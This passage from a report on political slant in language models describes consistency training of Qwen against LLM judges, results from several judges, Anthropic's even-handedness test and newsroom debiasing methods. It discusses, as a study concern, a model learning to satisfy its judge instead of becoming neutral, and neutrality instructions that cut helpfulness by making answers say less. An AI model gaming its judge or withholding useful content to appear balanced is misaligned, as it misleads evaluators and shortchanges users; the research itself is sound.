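2. They wrote two sets of 500 requests. One set asks how good or how bad a left-wing or right-wing position is. The other asks the model to "Tell me about" a topic, without a side.
3. For every topic in the second set, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two anchor texts, one with a subtle left-wing spin and one with a subtle right-wing spin.
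4. Qwen answered the requests, and Gemini judged the answers. It scored answers to the first set only for helpfulness. It placed answers to the second set on a scale from 1 (like the left anchor) to 5 (like the right anchor), and also scored their helpfulness.
5. The training made answers with high rewards more likely.

For the second set, the reward is the slant points multiplied by the helpfulness points:

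| Answer | Slant points | Helpfulness points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and informative | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and informative | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and informative | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Useless | 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the points prevents a model from scoring well by avoiding the question. An informative answer with a slight slant scores higher than an evasive one with no slant.

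The researchers tested the trained model on 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. The model had to describe, argue or give evidence that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong. A judge scored each pair of answers for sentiment consistency, meaning how similar their framing and tone were, and separately rated how helpful each answer was. The table shows both scores before and after training, according to four judges, with higher scores being better.

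| Judge | Sentiment consistency, before | After | Helpfulness, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 61.5% | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.4% | 56.6% | 45.5% | 95.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.1% | 59.8% | 53.8% | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.6% | 45.2% | 32.2% | 87.1% |

With GPT-5.5 as the judge, Grok 4.1 Fast was the best of the other models, scoring 47.4% and 87.6% on the two measures. But Grok scored higher than the trained Qwen on both when asked for a paragraph, the format closest to a news article. Wording also affected Grok's sentiment consistency, which was 70% on those requests and 18% on requests that began "Tell me how".

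### Becoming neutral or satisfying the judge

A model trained against a judge may learn what that judge rewards instead of what the researchers want. If Gemini scored certain stock phrases too highly, for example, Qwen could have learned to use them. This is unlikely to be the main reason the scores rose, because they rose with all four judges, and GPT-5.5 and Claude gave the trained model higher sentiment scores than Gemini did.

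It is harder to rule out a weakness that all the judges share, because the study by Kennedy and colleagues suggests that commercial models often make the same errors. The judges in training and testing also used the same list of 38 biased techniques, so Qwen may have learned to avoid those techniques and little else. Ratings from Democrats and Republicans who had never seen the list would be better evidence of neutrality.

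The anchors pose another problem, because the training treats the midpoint between them as balanced. If the left anchor is mild and the right anchor is extreme, the midpoint lies to the right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and checked whether the anchors in each pair differed clearly, which they did in about 94% of Gemini's pairs. But two texts can differ clearly without being equally far from the centre, so a pair that passes the check can still have a slanted midpoint. On a question where the evidence favours one side, even an exact midpoint would give the other side too much weight.

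Some pairs in the test are not true counterparts either. One pairs "systemic racism", an alleged injustice, with "rugged individualism", a personal ideal. An accurate writer would describe the harm in each quite differently, and the judge could count that difference as bias. John Riley raised the same objection to counting negative stories about two candidates, since one may deserve more of them.

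Still, the training seems to have changed more than the model's style. Phan and colleagues also had Qwen choose between US policy proposals and placed it on a scale where Bernie Sanders scores −11.4 and Donald Trump +9.7. Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0, although the training did not include choosing between policies. This is one of the few interventions to provide evidence that a model's free writing and its stated opinions can have a common cause.

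However, a model's policy choices appear only loosely linked to how evenly it writes. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0 on that scale, almost the same as Qwen before training, but its sentiment consistency was 38%, nearly twice Qwen's 20.9%. Grok 4.3 was right of centre, at +3.0, and treated the two sides less consistently (25.2%) than GPT-5.5.

None of these tests involved news articles. The "Tell me about" requests in training come closest to an ordinary news request because they don't specify a side, but the test of 50 pairs contains none. A model that argues equally well for and against rent limits could still slant its report on the Millford vote by opening with a landlord's complaint.

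### A developer's own test

Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a test of political even-handedness in 2025. As Phan and colleagues describe it, each item pairs requests for help from opposing sides of a dispute. A model passes if it helps both sides or declines to help either. The test also measures how often a model refuses and how often it brings up opposing views.

When Phan and colleagues ran this test, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, and Grok 4.3 scored 53%. Training raised Qwen's score from 82% to 98%. But Claude's sentiment consistency on the 50 pairs was only 39.3%, so a model can help both sides about equally often and still write about them differently.

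The test's format also limits what it can show about journalism, because each request comes from one side, as a campaigner's would. A reporter who wants a plain account of a council vote isn't asking the model to help either side, so any slant lies in which facts the model puts first. OpenAI's published evaluation scores single answers for five kinds of bias, so it can catch loaded language but not a difference in treatment that appears only when two answers are compared.

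The web version of Claude also has standing instructions from Anthropic to be even-handed. When Phan and colleagues added these to Claude Opus 4.7, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, as many answers went from fully to partly helpful. Neutrality instructions also made answers seem less slanted to readers in Hall's study. The fall in helpfulness suggests that such instructions can reduce apparent slant by making the model say less, which gives both sides less to object to.

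### Words, sources and frames

A newsroom that wants less slant can remove loaded words, balance the people quoted or change the frame. Each of these leaves some kinds of slant in place.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints*, focused on emotional wording. They trained a summariser called NeutraSum on left, centre and right reports of the same events. The training made its summaries more like experts' summaries and kept them equally far from left-wing and right-wing articles. On a word-list measure of emotional intensity, the source articles scored 2.44, the experts' summaries 1.48 and NeutraSum's 1.72. An earlier summariser without this training scored 1.75, so most of the reduction came from summarising itself.

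A word list can miss a change in meaning, as an example from the study shows. President Biden had cancelled a trip to Chicago. The right-wing article and the experts' summary linked this to stalled negotiations over his party's spending plans. NeutraSum's summary linked it to "a partisan divide over federal funding", a phrase from the centrist article, which was about a possible government shutdown. The wording is calm, but the summary gives a different cause and spreads the blame across both parties.

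Emotional words account for only part of the difference between outlets. Liu and colleagues measured average emotional intensity at 7.52 for left-leaning articles, 7.42 for right-leaning ones and 7.29 for centrist ones, and only the difference between left and centre was statistically significant. This is consistent with Feroz and Kunst, who found that milder words in headlines had no detectable effect on conservative readers.

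Balancing sources addresses a different problem. In the citation experiments, telling models not to favour an outlet did not produce balanced sourcing. Balance can also go too far. Phan and colleagues' list of biases includes giving equal space to unequal arguments.

Changing the frame can reduce slant that remains even when the wording is mild and both sides appear. For example, "The limit protects tenants, but it may discourage building" slightly favours the owners, and swapping the two halves favours the tenants. Consistency training could in principle address this, because its list of techniques includes emphasis, placement and the use of "but" to undercut a point. The training with two objectives also seems to change both wording and the balance of perspectives.

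Reframing carries the greatest risk of losing relevant criticism. Suppose an audit finds that the Millford council concealed the fall in building applications before the vote. Replacing "concealed" with "did not publish" removes an accusation that the audit supports. Reframing the story as "critics question the council's openness" presents the audit's finding as the critics' opinion.

A consistency standard handles this case better than a rule against harsh words. It allows "concealed" if the model would use the same word for a landlords' association that had hidden a rise in rents. Reporters seldom have a matching scandal on the other side for comparison, but researchers could invent one by swapping the parties in a set of notes and keeping every other fact the same. They could then check whether the model's criticism stays equally strong.
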